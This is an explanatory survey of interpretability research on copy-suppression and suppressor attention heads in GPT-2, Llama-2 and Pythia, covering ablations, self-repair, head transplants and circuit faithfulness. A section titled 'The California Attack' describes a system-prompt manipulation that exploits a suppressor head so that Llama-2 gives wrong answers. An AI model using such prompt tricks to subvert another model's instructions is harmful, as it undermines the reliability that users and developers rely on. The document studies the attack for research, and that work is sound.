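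If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the entries on the diagonal, where v and w are the same token, should be strongly negative. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to that token. Ten tokens picked at random would include it about 0.02 per cent of the time. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "their" and "the". Seeing one of these gives little reason to expect it again soon, so there may be little copying to suppress. The table also describes real text fairly well. When the head put more than 10 per cent of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24 per cent of cases.

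The QK table needs a different vector on each side. The query comes from the current position, and the rule is about what the model is predicting there, not which word stands there. So the query is an unembedding vector:

QK(w, v) = u_w · W_QK · e_v

This entry measures how strongly the head attends to an earlier v while the model is predicting w. The diagonal entry was the largest in 95.72 per cent of rows. For example, when the model is predicting "love", the head attends more strongly to an earlier "love" than it would to any other token in the vocabulary.

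GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into logits, so L10H7 might produce this result just by matching similar vectors, as the duplicate token heads do when they attend from the second "John" to the first. The researchers tested this by replacing u_w with e_w on the query side. The diagonal entries then ranked much lower in their rows, so the head isn't simply matching copies of the current word.

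Reading the weights gives tables that cover every token, including tokens that rarely appear in a sample of prompts. But the inputs to these tables are artificial, because in real text the residual stream at "and" contains much more than a prediction of "love".

### An ablation that keeps only the claimed mechanism

McDougall and colleagues therefore tested the rule on real text by removing everything the head does except copy suppression. Their ablation has an OV part and a QK part, which they could apply separately or together.

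The OV part of the ablation limits what the head can write. A head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each position it attends to. The ablation keeps only the component of each vector along the unembedding vector of the token at that position, and only if that component lowers the token's logit. If the head attends to "love", it can still suppress "love", but it can't promote "war" or have any other independent effect.

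The QK part limits which positions the head can use. At each point in the text, the researchers ranked the earlier tokens by how likely they were to come next, using the logit lens, which reads off the model's predictions partway through its layers. They kept the head's output from the top 5 per cent of these tokens and replaced its output from the others with an average.

They then compared the model's predictions before and after, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

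D = Σ_w P(w) log(P(w) / P′(w))

Here P is the model's normal distribution over next tokens and P′ is the distribution after the ablation. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. The share of the head's effect that the rule explains is

1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

D_CSPA is the average divergence under the copy suppression-preserving ablation. D_MA is the average divergence when the head's whole direct contribution to the output is replaced with its mean. For example, if removing the head shifted the predictions by 0.100 on average, and keeping only copy suppression left a shift of 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77 per cent of the effect.

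| Part of the ablation applied | Share of the effect preserved |
|---|---|
| OV part only | 81.1 per cent |
| QK part only | 95.2 per cent |
| Both | 76.9 per cent |

Most of the 23.1 per cent missing from the combined result comes from restricting what the head writes (the OV part), which loses 18.9 per cent on its own. The QK part alone loses 4.8 per cent, and the sum of the two losses is close to the combined loss.

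Some of what the OV part discards looks like copy suppression in a wider sense. When the head attends to "prisons", it may suppress "prison" even more than "prisons". In 42 per cent of the position pairs the researchers examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90 per cent of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as a plural, a capitalised form or a word with the same root. A rule that covered related tokens would probably explain more but take longer to state. The ablation also discards anything the head promotes, and any suppression of tokens that the model wasn't already predicting.

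The score also depends on the measure. The rule explains 82 per cent of the head's net effect on the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the token that actually follows). That figure lets helpful and harmful effects cancel, and the head is harmful almost as often as it is helpful. Counting the size of every change in loss, regardless of direction, lowers the share to 45 per cent. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens with very low probability, but a change in such a token's logit still affects the loss when that token is the one that follows. The 76.9 per cent is therefore a fair summary of how well the rule reproduces the model's predictions as a whole, but it overstates how well the rule captures the head's effect on the correct token in each case.

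Even a useless rule scores above zero. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same method to the other heads in the last three layers, many scored above 50 per cent on the separate OV and QK ablations. L10H7 still had the highest score, and the rule did better where the head mattered more, reaching 88.1 per cent in the top 1 per cent of cases. But readers should compare the 76.9 per cent with other heads' scores on the same test, just as they should compare a circuit's share of an effect with that of random components.

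### What the account leaves open

The rule predicts which token L10H7 will suppress, but McDougall and colleagues state that they can't explain precisely when, or how strongly, the head acts. The 95.2 per cent for the QK part doesn't fill this gap, though it can easily seem to. That ablation stops the head from using some positions and keeps the real attention weights for the rest, so it shows that the head does little with tokens the model isn't predicting, but not that one could calculate how much attention "love" will get.

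A harder test checked whether the head reads only the prediction. The researchers recomputed the attention to each earlier token using only the part of the residual stream that points along that token's unembedding vector, and left the head's output alone. If the head reads only the prediction, this should change very little, but it preserved only 25 per cent of the head's effect, compared with 95.2 per cent with the real attention weights.

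Allowing for related words and fitting a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61 per cent. That is a big improvement, but it required about 100,000 fitted numbers, which a person could hardly state as a rule. The adjusted version still gave clearly different predictions in 57 of 6,000 cases, and in 39 of those 57 the head was attending most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues take this to mean that their method failed to detect some cases of copy suppression, not that the head was doing an unrelated job.

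They also looked for the missing input in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The attention score is a product of a query and a key, and both are sums over earlier components, so they could split the score into a term for each pair of components. The largest terms combined a query from the layer-9 name movers with a key from the first MLP, as the rule predicts. But when they split the name movers' output into a part along the unembedding vector of the correct name and a part perpendicular to it, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more to the head's preference for that name. They don't know what this part represents. The two parts tend to matter on the same prompts, so the perpendicular part is less likely to be a second, independent cause of the head's attention.

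The keys were also more complex than the table shows. In the cases where the head was most useful, its attention to its top two tokens averaged 0.21. Restricting the keys to the single-token vectors used in the table lowered this attention by a median of 0.09.

### The suppressor heads of Llama-2

Wang and colleagues followed much the same steps with the suppressor heads they had found in Llama-2, beginning with the OV circuit. They fed in the embedding of a token i, unembedded the head's output as though nothing else were in the residual stream, and called the resulting log-odds of a token j R(i → j). The suppression score is then

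average over i ≠ j of [ R(i → i) − R(i → j) ]

A negative score means that a head tends to suppress a token it attends to more than it suppresses other tokens. The ten most important heads had a mean score of −1.22 (standard deviation 0.80), compared with 0.12 (standard deviation 0.40) for the remaining heads. The top ten also gave the forbidden word 19.64 per cent of their attention on average, compared with 0.86 per cent for the rest.

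So far this looks like a family of heads that attend to the forbidden word and lower its score. The averages hide a lot of variation, however, as these four heads show:

| Model and head | Place in the ranking | Attention to the forbidden word | Mean suppression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, L18H9 | 1st | 57.1 per cent | −2.5 |
| Llama-2-7b, L31H27 | 12th | 0.04 per cent | −0.4 |
| Llama-2-13b, L34H6 | 2nd | 40.2 per cent | −2.5 |
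| Llama-2-13b, L39H23 | 3rd | 1.04 per cent | −0.5 |

L18H9 fits the description well, but L31H27 doesn't fit it at all. L31H27 gives the forbidden word only 0.04 per cent of its attention, so it can copy almost nothing from that position and must lower the word's score mainly through what it copies from elsewhere in the prompt. Its suppression score doesn't distinguish it either, because about one in ten of the unimportant heads would score −0.4 or lower if their scores follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues found a head outside the circuit, L19H13, that attends to the forbidden word more than L31H27 does and has a more suppressive OV circuit. These two properties alone are therefore not enough to identify this model's suppressor heads.

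The suppression score may also be unreliable for heads in late layers. It is computed from each token's raw embedding, but a head in layer 31 reads a vector to which 31 earlier layers have added. Even in GPT-2, McDougall and colleagues found that the raw embedding was the wrong input and used the output of the first MLP instead. The score of −0.4 for L31H27 therefore measures how the head would respond to a vector it probably never receives.

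### Why the attention resisted explanation

Wang and colleagues then asked why the heads attend to the forbidden word, which is the QK half of the problem. They report that after moderate effort they couldn't fully reverse-engineer the attention mechanism of a single suppressor head.

Their experiments on L18H9 show that its attention depends on what earlier layers add to both the key and the query. They kept the query at the last position fixed and gave the head earlier versions of the key, taken from the forbidden word's position after only some of the preceding layers had run. The head didn't reach its full attention until those layers had added their output. The same happened when they kept the key fixed and used earlier versions of the query.

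When "California" enters the model, its vector represents only the word itself. The words before it make it forbidden, and attention heads have to carry that information to its position. The query is computed at the marker that closes the user's message. This marker is the same in every prompt, so its vector initially contains nothing about bridges or states, and everything that makes the query specific to the prompt comes from earlier layers.

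The researchers also combined the query from a run that forbade the right answer with the key from a run that forbade another word. The resulting attention correlated strongly with the attention in the ordinary run. The correlation was also strong when they scrambled the information about the forbidden word's position. L18H9 therefore doesn't depend on the query and key referring to the same word, or on where the ban appears in the prompt. Its key probably carries something closer to "this is the forbidden word" than to "this is California".

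That is different from copy suppression, where a prediction of "love" should draw the head to "love" in particular. Yet the top Llama-2 heads resemble L10H7 in that their attention to the forbidden word rises with how much the model might expect it. They attend to it most when it is the right answer, less when it is a plausible wrong one such as "Florida", and least when it is irrelevant, such as "floor". Wang and colleagues infer that the ban alone can't determine where every head attends. L27H29 supports this, since it tends to attend to "California" even when the prompt forbids something else, a weakness that the researchers exploited to trick the model.

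A rule for L18H9 might be that it attends to the banned word, more strongly if the model was about to output it, and lowers that word's logit. This rule is useful, but it leaves out how the head recognises a ban and how the model's expectation of the word strengthens the head's attention. Explaining these would require tracing the query and key back through the components that built them. L18H9 receives input from 595 components (18 layers of 32 heads and an MLP, plus the initial vector), so its attention score at a given pair of positions is a sum of 595 × 595 terms, or about 354,000. The same count for L10H7 gives about 17,000. Neither count includes the work of explaining what each component computes. Most of the terms are probably small, but researchers would still have to find the ones that aren't.

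L10H7 was easier to explain because both of its circuits can be read in terms of tokens. The query roughly resembles a predicted token, the key roughly resembles a token in the text, and the output lowers the score of that token, so a person can inspect a diagonal and state a rule. In L18H9, the output can be read this way but the attention can't, because "forbidden word" isn't an entry in the vocabulary and so has no row or column in a token table.

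Even so, whether a head counts as explained depends partly on the standard. Wang and colleagues wanted the exact attention mechanism. By that standard L10H7 isn't explained either, because its predicted-token rule preserved only 25 per cent of the head's effect when the rule had to supply the attention weights. McDougall and colleagues reached 76.9 per cent with a test that used the model's real attention weights, and the Llama-2 study has no comparable figure. One could test L18H9 by keeping its real attention to the forbidden word, allowing it only to lower that word's logit, averaging out everything else, and measuring how much of its suppression survives. L18H9 might do well, since it puts 57.1 per cent of its attention on the word and has a strongly suppressive OV circuit, but L31H27 would almost certainly fail.

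### Copy suppression in other models

McDougall and colleagues repeated their QK analysis on GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out were among the three that most reduced the model's preference for the correct name on the Mary and John task. They also found weaker signs of copy suppression in the Pythia models, but they don't claim to understand the mechanism in either case.

When a prompt contains a false statement, a model may either repeat it or give the true answer it learned in training. Earlier researchers had suggested that certain heads favour the truth by suppressing false statements. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) argues that these heads, including L10H7, suppress copying in general, so strengthening them can also suppress a correct fact when the prompt contains it. The rule for "love" predicts this, since it does not mention truth. But the paper also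 reports that the behaviour of heads depends on the subject matter, and that heads in larger models are more specialised by category. The rule would need additions to cover these findings, because it mentions only predicted tokens and earlier tokens.

Heads can also suppress copies without reading a prediction first. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes copy suppression in small models that sort lists of numbers, where the suppressing head can't read the output of the other heads. It therefore can't be correcting an error that one of them has already written. It seems to make slight adjustments to a dominant copying head. Two heads can thus write similar things for different reasons, and evidence about a head's OV circuit doesn't establish what its QK circuit does.

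McDougall and colleagues left open how suppression develops, but one of their guesses was that models learn to copy too readily early in training and then develop heads to restrain it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides some evidence by tracing this sequence in models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on sentences with a repeated name. Writing the repeated name already does harm early in training, when the models score below chance, and suppression develops later. The study examines the head in each fully trained model whose removal most weakens the preference for the right name. These heads give the second mention of the repeated name 93, 34 and 53 per cent of their attention respectively, and all three lower its logit. They suppress the wrong name, whereas L10H7 suppresses the right one, so a suppressor head does not always work against the correct answer.

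### Later work on queries and keys

Explaining attention is a harder problem and has become its own line of research. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) criticises treating an attention pattern as an explanation, because the pattern doesn't show why the model attended to a particular token. The alternative is to describe queries and keys in terms of features, which are properties of the input that needn't correspond to any single token. "Forbidden word" could be one. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) looks for features in the singular value decomposition of a head's weights, on the assumption that a head attends to a pair of tokens because each contains certain features.

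*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives a worked example from a model that was trained further to reduce the number of active attention links. In a task about opposites, a few heads attend from position 8 to position 5. The paper identifies the features at each position that produce this attention. Those at position 5, the key side, include features for "large" and "opposite". This kind of explanation is missing for L18H9, although the example comes from a model whose attention the researchers had deliberately simplified.

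A head that takes input from earlier layers can sometimes still be explained. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Some of their heads copy a word from an earlier passage by matching its neighbours, which they can do only because heads in the first layer have recorded what those neighbours are. Splitting the attention score by source showed that the term in which the expected first-layer heads supplied both query and key reached 2.7 to 8.3, while every other term stayed below 2.4. Because one term dominates and there is only one earlier layer to trace, a person can state the rule. The OV side fit the rule less closely, since in one representative head the copied word ranked first for only about one in five tokens.

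In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices themselves into simpler parts, each of which reads one direction in the residual stream. An attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of query parts and key parts. In the second layer of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, they found 15 active query parts and 48 active key parts, which form 720 possible pairs. Some pairs have a clear meaning. In one, the query part responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs and the key part responds to "it", so together they detect phrases such as "it is".

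Most of these parts extend over several heads. One head in that layer attends mainly to the previous token, and a researcher working head by head would call it the previous-token head. But Bushnaq and colleagues traced this attention to a single pair of parts, and removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it strongly or moderately. If Llama-2's suppressor heads share parts in this way, some of the differences between them may come from dividing one mechanism by head. Nobody has yet tried this analysis on a model of that size, and L31H27, which barely attends to the forbidden word, would still need a separate explanation.

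## Testing whether one head can do the job alone

Several of Llama-2's suppressor heads attend to the forbidden word and lower its score, but a head that does this on average may still depend on the others to enforce the ban. Ranking the heads doesn't show how much it depends on them. To test a head, researchers can change the prompt so that the head's supposed rule leads to a wrong answer, and see whether the model gives that answer. They can also remove the head and see what the model loses, or transplant it into a model that lacks the behaviour and see what that model gains.

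All three tests can mislead. New words in a prompt affect many components besides the head being tested, so a wrong answer doesn't show that this head caused it. After a head is removed, other components may compensate, so a normally important head can look unimportant. A transplanted head receives inputs unlike those it trained on, so a poor result may reflect bad inputs rather than a minor role. A good result depends partly on what the receiving model could already do.

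### The California Attack

When the prompt forbids the irrelevant word "floor", Llama-2-7b-chat completes the sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge with "California" 96.3 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues designed what they called the California Attack to exploit head L27H29's tendency to attend to "California". They changed only the opening of the system prompt, to "You are an obedient assistant from California", and kept the ban on "floor". The probability of "California" fell to 17.7 per cent, and the top answer became "San Francisco", which isn't a state.

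The attack exploits heads that lower the score of whatever they attend to, which enforces a ban only if they attend to the forbidden word and nothing else. The altered prompt adds the word "California", and these heads attend to it and suppress it even though it isn't forbidden. The size of the effect is surprising because, as Wang and colleagues point out, models tend to repeat words from their prompt.

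To check that the suppressor components caused the wrong answer, the researchers patched the components' outputs from the run without the two extra words into the run under attack. The log-odds below are in base 10, and the last two columns are calculated from the reported probabilities.

| Components restored | Probability of "California" | Log-odds | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
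| None | 17.7 per cent | −0.67 | 0 |
| Top suppressor head | 37.3 per cent | −0.23 | 21 per cent |
| Top three suppressor heads | 59.9 per cent | 0.17 | 40 per cent |
| Top three heads and top four MLPs | 94.3 per cent | 1.22 | 91 per cent |
| (Prompt without the attack) | 96.3 per cent | 1.42 | 100 per cent |

The attack lowers the log-odds from 1.42 to −0.67, a loss of 2.08, which cuts the odds about 120-fold. Restoring the top head recovers 0.44 of this loss, or 21 per cent. An actual ban on the right answer lowers the log-odds by 3.055 on average in this model, so on this one prompt a harmless mention of "California" has about two thirds of the average effect of a ban.

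Whether one head is enough to undo the attack depends on what we count. With only the top head restored, "California" is the top answer again, so a researcher who looked only at the top answer would call the repair a success. In log-odds, nearly four fifths of the damage remains. The four MLPs bring back about half of the loss, more than the three heads do, although Wang and colleagues had left MLPs out of their analysis. (The researchers restored the MLPs last, and the split might differ if they had restored them first.)

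The patching shows which components carry the effect to the output, but not why they respond to the two words as they do. An assistant "from California" may just be more likely to name a city than a state, and restoring the last components in the chain would undo the effect in that case too. Two more prompts would help separate the explanations. The first would replace "from California" with "from Florida", which should barely change the probability of "California" if the heads suppress the word they attend to. The second would keep "from California" but drop the ban. Copy suppression doesn't need a ban, so if the probability of "California" fell just as far without one, the attack would be exploiting a general tendency of the model rather than a fault in how it handles forbidden words.

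Wang and colleagues found other attacks of this kind. Describing the model as an assistant "to Trump" interfered with its answer to a question about the 45th president of the United States. The California Attack also worked on Llama-2-13b-chat. Without the extra words, the model gave "California" a probability of 93.91 per cent; with them, its top answer was "Sure thing!", at 47.52 per cent. This looks less like suppression of one word than the 7b result does, because the model also dropped the required format. Wang and colleagues report no patching for 13b that would show whether suppressor heads were involved.

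The researchers tried variations of the earlier prompts on the 70b model and found no California Attack. They suggest that the larger model may have better heuristics or cleaner circuits, but caution that they may not have tried hard enough. They had found the attack by studying the heads' QK circuits by hand, which they did in detail only for 7b because the larger models were much harder to work with. Their failure to find it on 70b is therefore weak evidence that the 70b model's heads follow a better rule.

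### Why removal can understate a head

Removing an important head can do little damage because later components may change to make up for its loss, an effect called self-repair. In the circuit for Mary and John, ablating all three name movers reduced GPT-2 Small's logit difference by only 5 per cent. McDougall and colleagues used their account of copy suppression to explain part of this self-repair.

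Two groups of heads behave differently when the name movers are removed. The negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, normally suppress the name movers' prediction of "Mary", so they have little to suppress without it. The backup heads copy the names they attend to. The name movers' output makes them attend to names less, so they copy more when the name movers are removed.

To measure how much each head contributes to the repair, McDougall and colleagues compared its direct contribution to Mary's lead before the ablation (x) and after it (y):

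share of self-repair due to head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

where the sum runs over the heads downstream of the name movers. In an invented example, the name movers add 3 to Mary's lead, a negative head subtracts 1 and a backup head adds nothing, for a total of 2. After the ablation, the negative head stops subtracting and the backup head adds 1, so the total is 1. The negative head and the backup head have each changed by 1 and account for half of the repair. Removing the name movers has lowered the total by only 1, although they had been contributing 3.

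In GPT-2 Small, the two negative heads together account for 39 per cent of the self-repair on one task under one ablation. Most of the rest comes from other heads that the copy suppression rule doesn't describe. McDougall and colleagues also removed the part that directly predicts "Mary" from the name movers' effect on later heads. Most backup heads responded much as before, so they seem to react to something else in the name movers' output, which the researchers couldn't identify.

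One suppression head can also compensate for the loss of another. If L10H7 has already lowered the score of a predicted word, L11H10 has less left to suppress. Removing L10H7 leaves that score higher, so L11H10 suppresses the word more strongly. A researcher who removed only one of these heads and saw little change might wrongly conclude that the model barely uses copy suppression.

First-order patching prevents later components from responding to a change, so their responses don't distort the ranking of Llama-2's components. However, the ranking can't be used to tell how much suppression would remain without one of the top heads.

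### The Hydra effect and later explanations

Self-repair also occurs outside GPT-2 and on prompts other than sentences about names. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts, then measured how each later layer's direct contribution to the top answer changed. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more. They named the effect after the Hydra of Greek myth, which grew new heads to replace severed ones.

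Many late MLPs also compensated for a missing attention layer. They normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the attention layers and MLPs together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 10 to a logit lowers it by only 3, so the layer would look less important than one that adds 4 and whose loss later layers don't make up for.

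McGrath and colleagues also ruled out dropout, the suggested cause of the backup heads in GPT-2, as a general explanation for self-repair, because Chinchilla shows self-repair and was trained without dropout. It is still unclear why a model would develop backups for damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, so a model with backups learns better.

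Components that seem to step in after an ablation may not be repairing the loss. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that these components were already responding to the signal before it was removed. An ablation compares only two states, with the signal and without it, so it can't show whether a component switches on when the signal is lost or always responds in proportion to it.

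To separate these possibilities, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two MLP neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then set these neurons to a range of values, or doses. A dose of 1 is the neurons' normal value, 0 is halfway between their values for the true and the false version of a statement, and −1 is their value for the opposite version. Between 1 and −1, the contribution of a later unit, such as a single neuron, was close to a straight line:

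contribution at dose λ = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the unit contributes at dose 0, and the slope γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the verdict more strongly as the signal grows. Of the 81 units the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at held-out doses, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A unit whose contribution didn't change until the signal was almost gone would not give a straight line.

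This account covers backup heads as well as negative ones. Suppose a head has an own value of 1 and a γ of −1. It contributes 0 in the intact model (1 − 1 = 0) and 1 when the signal is at 0. Ablating the component that produces the signal removes the −1 that cancelled the head's own value, so the head looks as if it has switched on, even though its own value hasn't changed.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their account on GPT-2 Small and the sentences about Mary and John. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three did not follow it, so the account is incomplete even on the task where researchers first saw self-repair. In the four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and chose units whose weights promote or suppress words connected with truth or falsity, so the high proportion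 of counterweights may not hold for other units.

Because the relationship is a straight line, the amount of self-repair a study measures depends on how it ablates the head. Replacing the head's output with zero, with an average or with its value on another prompt sets the signal to different doses, and the dose also varies from prompt to prompt. Two studies could therefore ablate the same head and correctly report different amounts of self-repair.

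Some of the response may come from the model's final rescaling step rather than from any component. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the unembedding, so removing one large vector can enlarge the effect of everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda had attributed part of self-repair to this rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in the cases they checked. However, their intervention changes a signal without necessarily shrinking the residual stream, so rescaling may matter more in ablations that remove a whole component.

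In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten of Pythia-410M's retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one by one, leaving each out as they removed the next. With each removal, the backup response grew and copy suppression weakened, until almost no suppression remained after the tenth. Repair that comes from weakening suppression is then used up, so a researcher who removes one head may see more compensation per head than one who removes ten.

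The same study also cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads responded, but the backup heads, which had compensated after the full removal, hardly changed or contributed slightly less. The full removal must therefore trigger the backup heads at least partly through other components, so explaining their response would also require explaining those components.

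### Transplanting a suppressor head

The third test requires a model that lacks the behaviour but into which the head can be inserted. An earlier version of the same model is a good candidate, and the Pythia developers published snapshots of their models from throughout training. *Copying Before Suppression* uses these snapshots to follow one suppressor head in each of three models as the models learn to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John.

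All three models get worse at the task before they get better. A prompt counts as correct if the right name has a higher logit than the repeated one, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy starts near this level, falls to 0.317 in the 160M model, 0.293 in the 410M model and 0.363 in the 1B model, then climbs to nearly 1. The low point comes within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. It also appears in nine other training runs of the 160M model, with an average accuracy of 0.277.

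Meanwhile, the 160M model keeps getting better at predicting ordinary text, so the fall doesn't reflect a general problem with training. The early preference for "John" is only a preference between the two names. At the low point, the model gives the repeated name a probability of about 2.4 per cent and the right name 1.2 per cent, and on nearly 99 per cent of prompts its top prediction is neither.

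The researchers trace the wrong preference to heads that copy the repeated name. They selected a set of these heads on one group of prompts and tested them on another. In the test, they replaced each head's output at the last position with its average on prompts in which no name repeats. This moved the logit difference towards the right name in all three models, by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. In a further test on the 160M model, the chosen heads had an effect of 1.092, while 200 other sets, matched for properties such as attention to names, had effects between −0.023 and 0.056.

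To check what these heads copy, the researchers changed only the information the heads read from the first mention of the repeated name. When this information came from a prompt with a different name in that position, the heads began to favour that name. So their effect on the score of "John" depends on the name in that position.

The suppressor head, by contrast, hardly takes part at this stage. In the 160M model, it gives the second "John" 0.9 per cent of its attention at step 2,000, but 85 per cent at step 3,000, when accuracy is recovering. The timing fits, but it doesn't show how much of the recovery the head causes, so the researchers tested that in two ways.

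For the removal test, they replaced the head's output in the fully trained model with its average over the prompts. For the transplant, they copied the head's trained weights into the same place in the early model, left everything else unchanged and ran the model normally. The head therefore had to compute its output from the early model's residual stream. The removal shares in the table are calculated from the reported logit differences.

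| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, early model | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Early model with the mature head | 0.849 | 1.876 | 0.984 |
| Mature model without the head | 1.131 | 1.337 | 1.634 |
| Logit difference, mature model | 3.790 | 3.093 | 3.226 |
| Accuracy, early model with the mature head | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy, mature model without the head | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
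| Share of the gap lost by removal | 58.5 per cent | 46.2 per cent | 42.2 per cent |
| Share of the gap closed by transplant | 35.3 per cent | 67.9 per cent | 40.5 per cent |

In the 160M model, the gap between the early and the mature model is 3.790 − (−0.753) = 4.543. Removing the head from the mature model produces a drop of 3.790 − 1.131 = 2.659, or 58.5 per cent of the gap. Adding it to the early model produces a gain of 0.849 − (−0.753) = 1.602, or 35.3 per cent. So the same head accounts for over half of the improvement by one test and about a third by the other.

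If the head's contribution simply added to that of the other components, the two shares would be about the same. Write f(head, rest) for the logit difference with a given version of the head and of the rest of the model:

loss from removal = f(mature, mature) − f(average, mature)

gain from transplant = f(mature, early) − f(early, early)

The two tests measure the head's effect against different versions of the rest of the model. A mature head transplanted into an early model receives less developed inputs, which could make it less effective and lower the transplant share. Removing the head from the mature model may trigger self-repair that hides part of the loss, which would lower the removal share. The transplant share is larger in the 410M model and the two shares are nearly equal in the 1B model, so we can't treat either test as a cautious estimate of the other. The study doesn't establish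 why the order changes.

How the heads were chosen may also affect the comparison. When heads are chosen by how much damage their removal does, their measured effect tends to be a little too high. The researchers didn't use the transplant to choose the heads, so its results are more independent of the selection.

To test whether any weights from a better model would help a worse one, the researchers transplanted eight randomly chosen heads at once, leaving out the suppressor and the heads that most strongly promote the right name. These closed −4.7, 10.7 and 5.9 per cent of the gap in the three models, much less than the suppressor alone did. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 in the early 160M model only raised the logit difference from −0.753 to −0.535, so training had changed what the head did, not just how strongly it did it.

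In the 160M model, inserting the mature head's output into the early model, instead of transplanting its weights, raised the logit difference by 0.583, or about 13 per cent of the gap, compared with 0.013 for a head whose output was of similar size. This is a third estimate of the same head's share. A transplanted head can respond to the early model, whereas an inserted output stays fixed.

Even a successful transplant relies on other components. When the researchers replaced the output of the first MLP in the mature 160M model with its output on a prompt without a repeated name, the suppressor's attention to the second "John" fell from 93 to 68 per cent. None of this effect travelled directly from the MLP to the head, so it must have passed through components in between. The suppressor also needs other heads to promote the right name while it pushes down the wrong one. In the 410M model,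 adding the eight heads that most strongly promote the right name raised the share of the gap closed from 67.9 to 88.1 per cent.

The detailed account applies only to these three models. In two independently trained GPT-2 models, replacing the future suppressor's output had almost no effect early in training and a large effect at the end, so suppression develops late there too. But suppression came from different heads in the two models, so a head's position in the network does not reliably indicate its role, even in models with the same design.

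### What it means for a head to be responsible

A head can be responsible for a behaviour in at least three senses. It contributes if its output changes the result while the other components stay as they are. It is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if supplying it produces the behaviour. Whether a head is necessary or sufficient depends on what we count as the behaviour. The 160M model still ranks the right name first 78 per cent of the time without the suppressor head, so the head is necessary for a logit difference of 3.79 but not for ranking the right name first on most prompts. Placing the head in the early model is sufficient to make that model's average preference correct, but not to make it match the mature model.

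Whether a head is necessary depends on the rest of the model. If two heads can each supply an answer, neither is necessary. Likewise, if a model has several circuits for one task, no single circuit is necessary. McGrath and colleagues ask whether we should then hold responsible the component that has the effect in the intact model or the ones that compensate after its removal. They suggest that theories of actual causation, which philosophers and computer scientists developed for cases of this kind, may help. Suppose head A supplies the answer and head B would do so only if A were missing. Removing A doesn't change the answer, even though A produced it. One way to show A's role is to remove A while keeping B inactive, as it was in the intact model. The answer would then change, so A counts as a cause. Measuring a head's direct effect with all later components frozen is a test of the same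 kind.

First-order patching shows that Llama-2's suppressor heads contribute to the suppression, but that no single head is sufficient to produce all of it. To test whether a head is necessary, a researcher would have to remove it and recompute the later layers' outputs.

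## Checking a circuit as a whole

First-order patching can't show whether the 35 Llama-2 components would together suppress a forbidden word without the rest of the model. To check a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, run the model again and compare the output with the full model's.

Recent studies mostly define circuits by their edges, the connections through which one component receives another's output. GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 edges, counting a head's query, key and value inputs separately. A circuit can therefore include a head but leave out most of the connections into it.

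### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, run with the rest of the model ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compute it as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is a measure such as Mary's lead over John, and "nothing" is the model with every edge ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. The score can exceed 1 if the ablation removes parts that work against the behaviour, as the negative name movers do.

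A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour, and minimal if it includes nothing else. A faithful circuit isn't necessarily either. For example, an invented model has three components, A, B and D. A adds 3 to Mary's lead, B also adds 3 but only when A is ablated, and D adds nothing. Mary's lead is 3 in the full model and 0 when all three are ablated.

| Circuit | Lead with only the circuit | Faithfulness | Lead with only the rest | Result |
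|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | Faithful but incomplete |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | Faithful but incomplete |
| A and B | 3 | 1 | 0 | Faithful, complete and minimal |
| A, B and D | 3 | 1 | 0 | Faithful and complete but not minimal |

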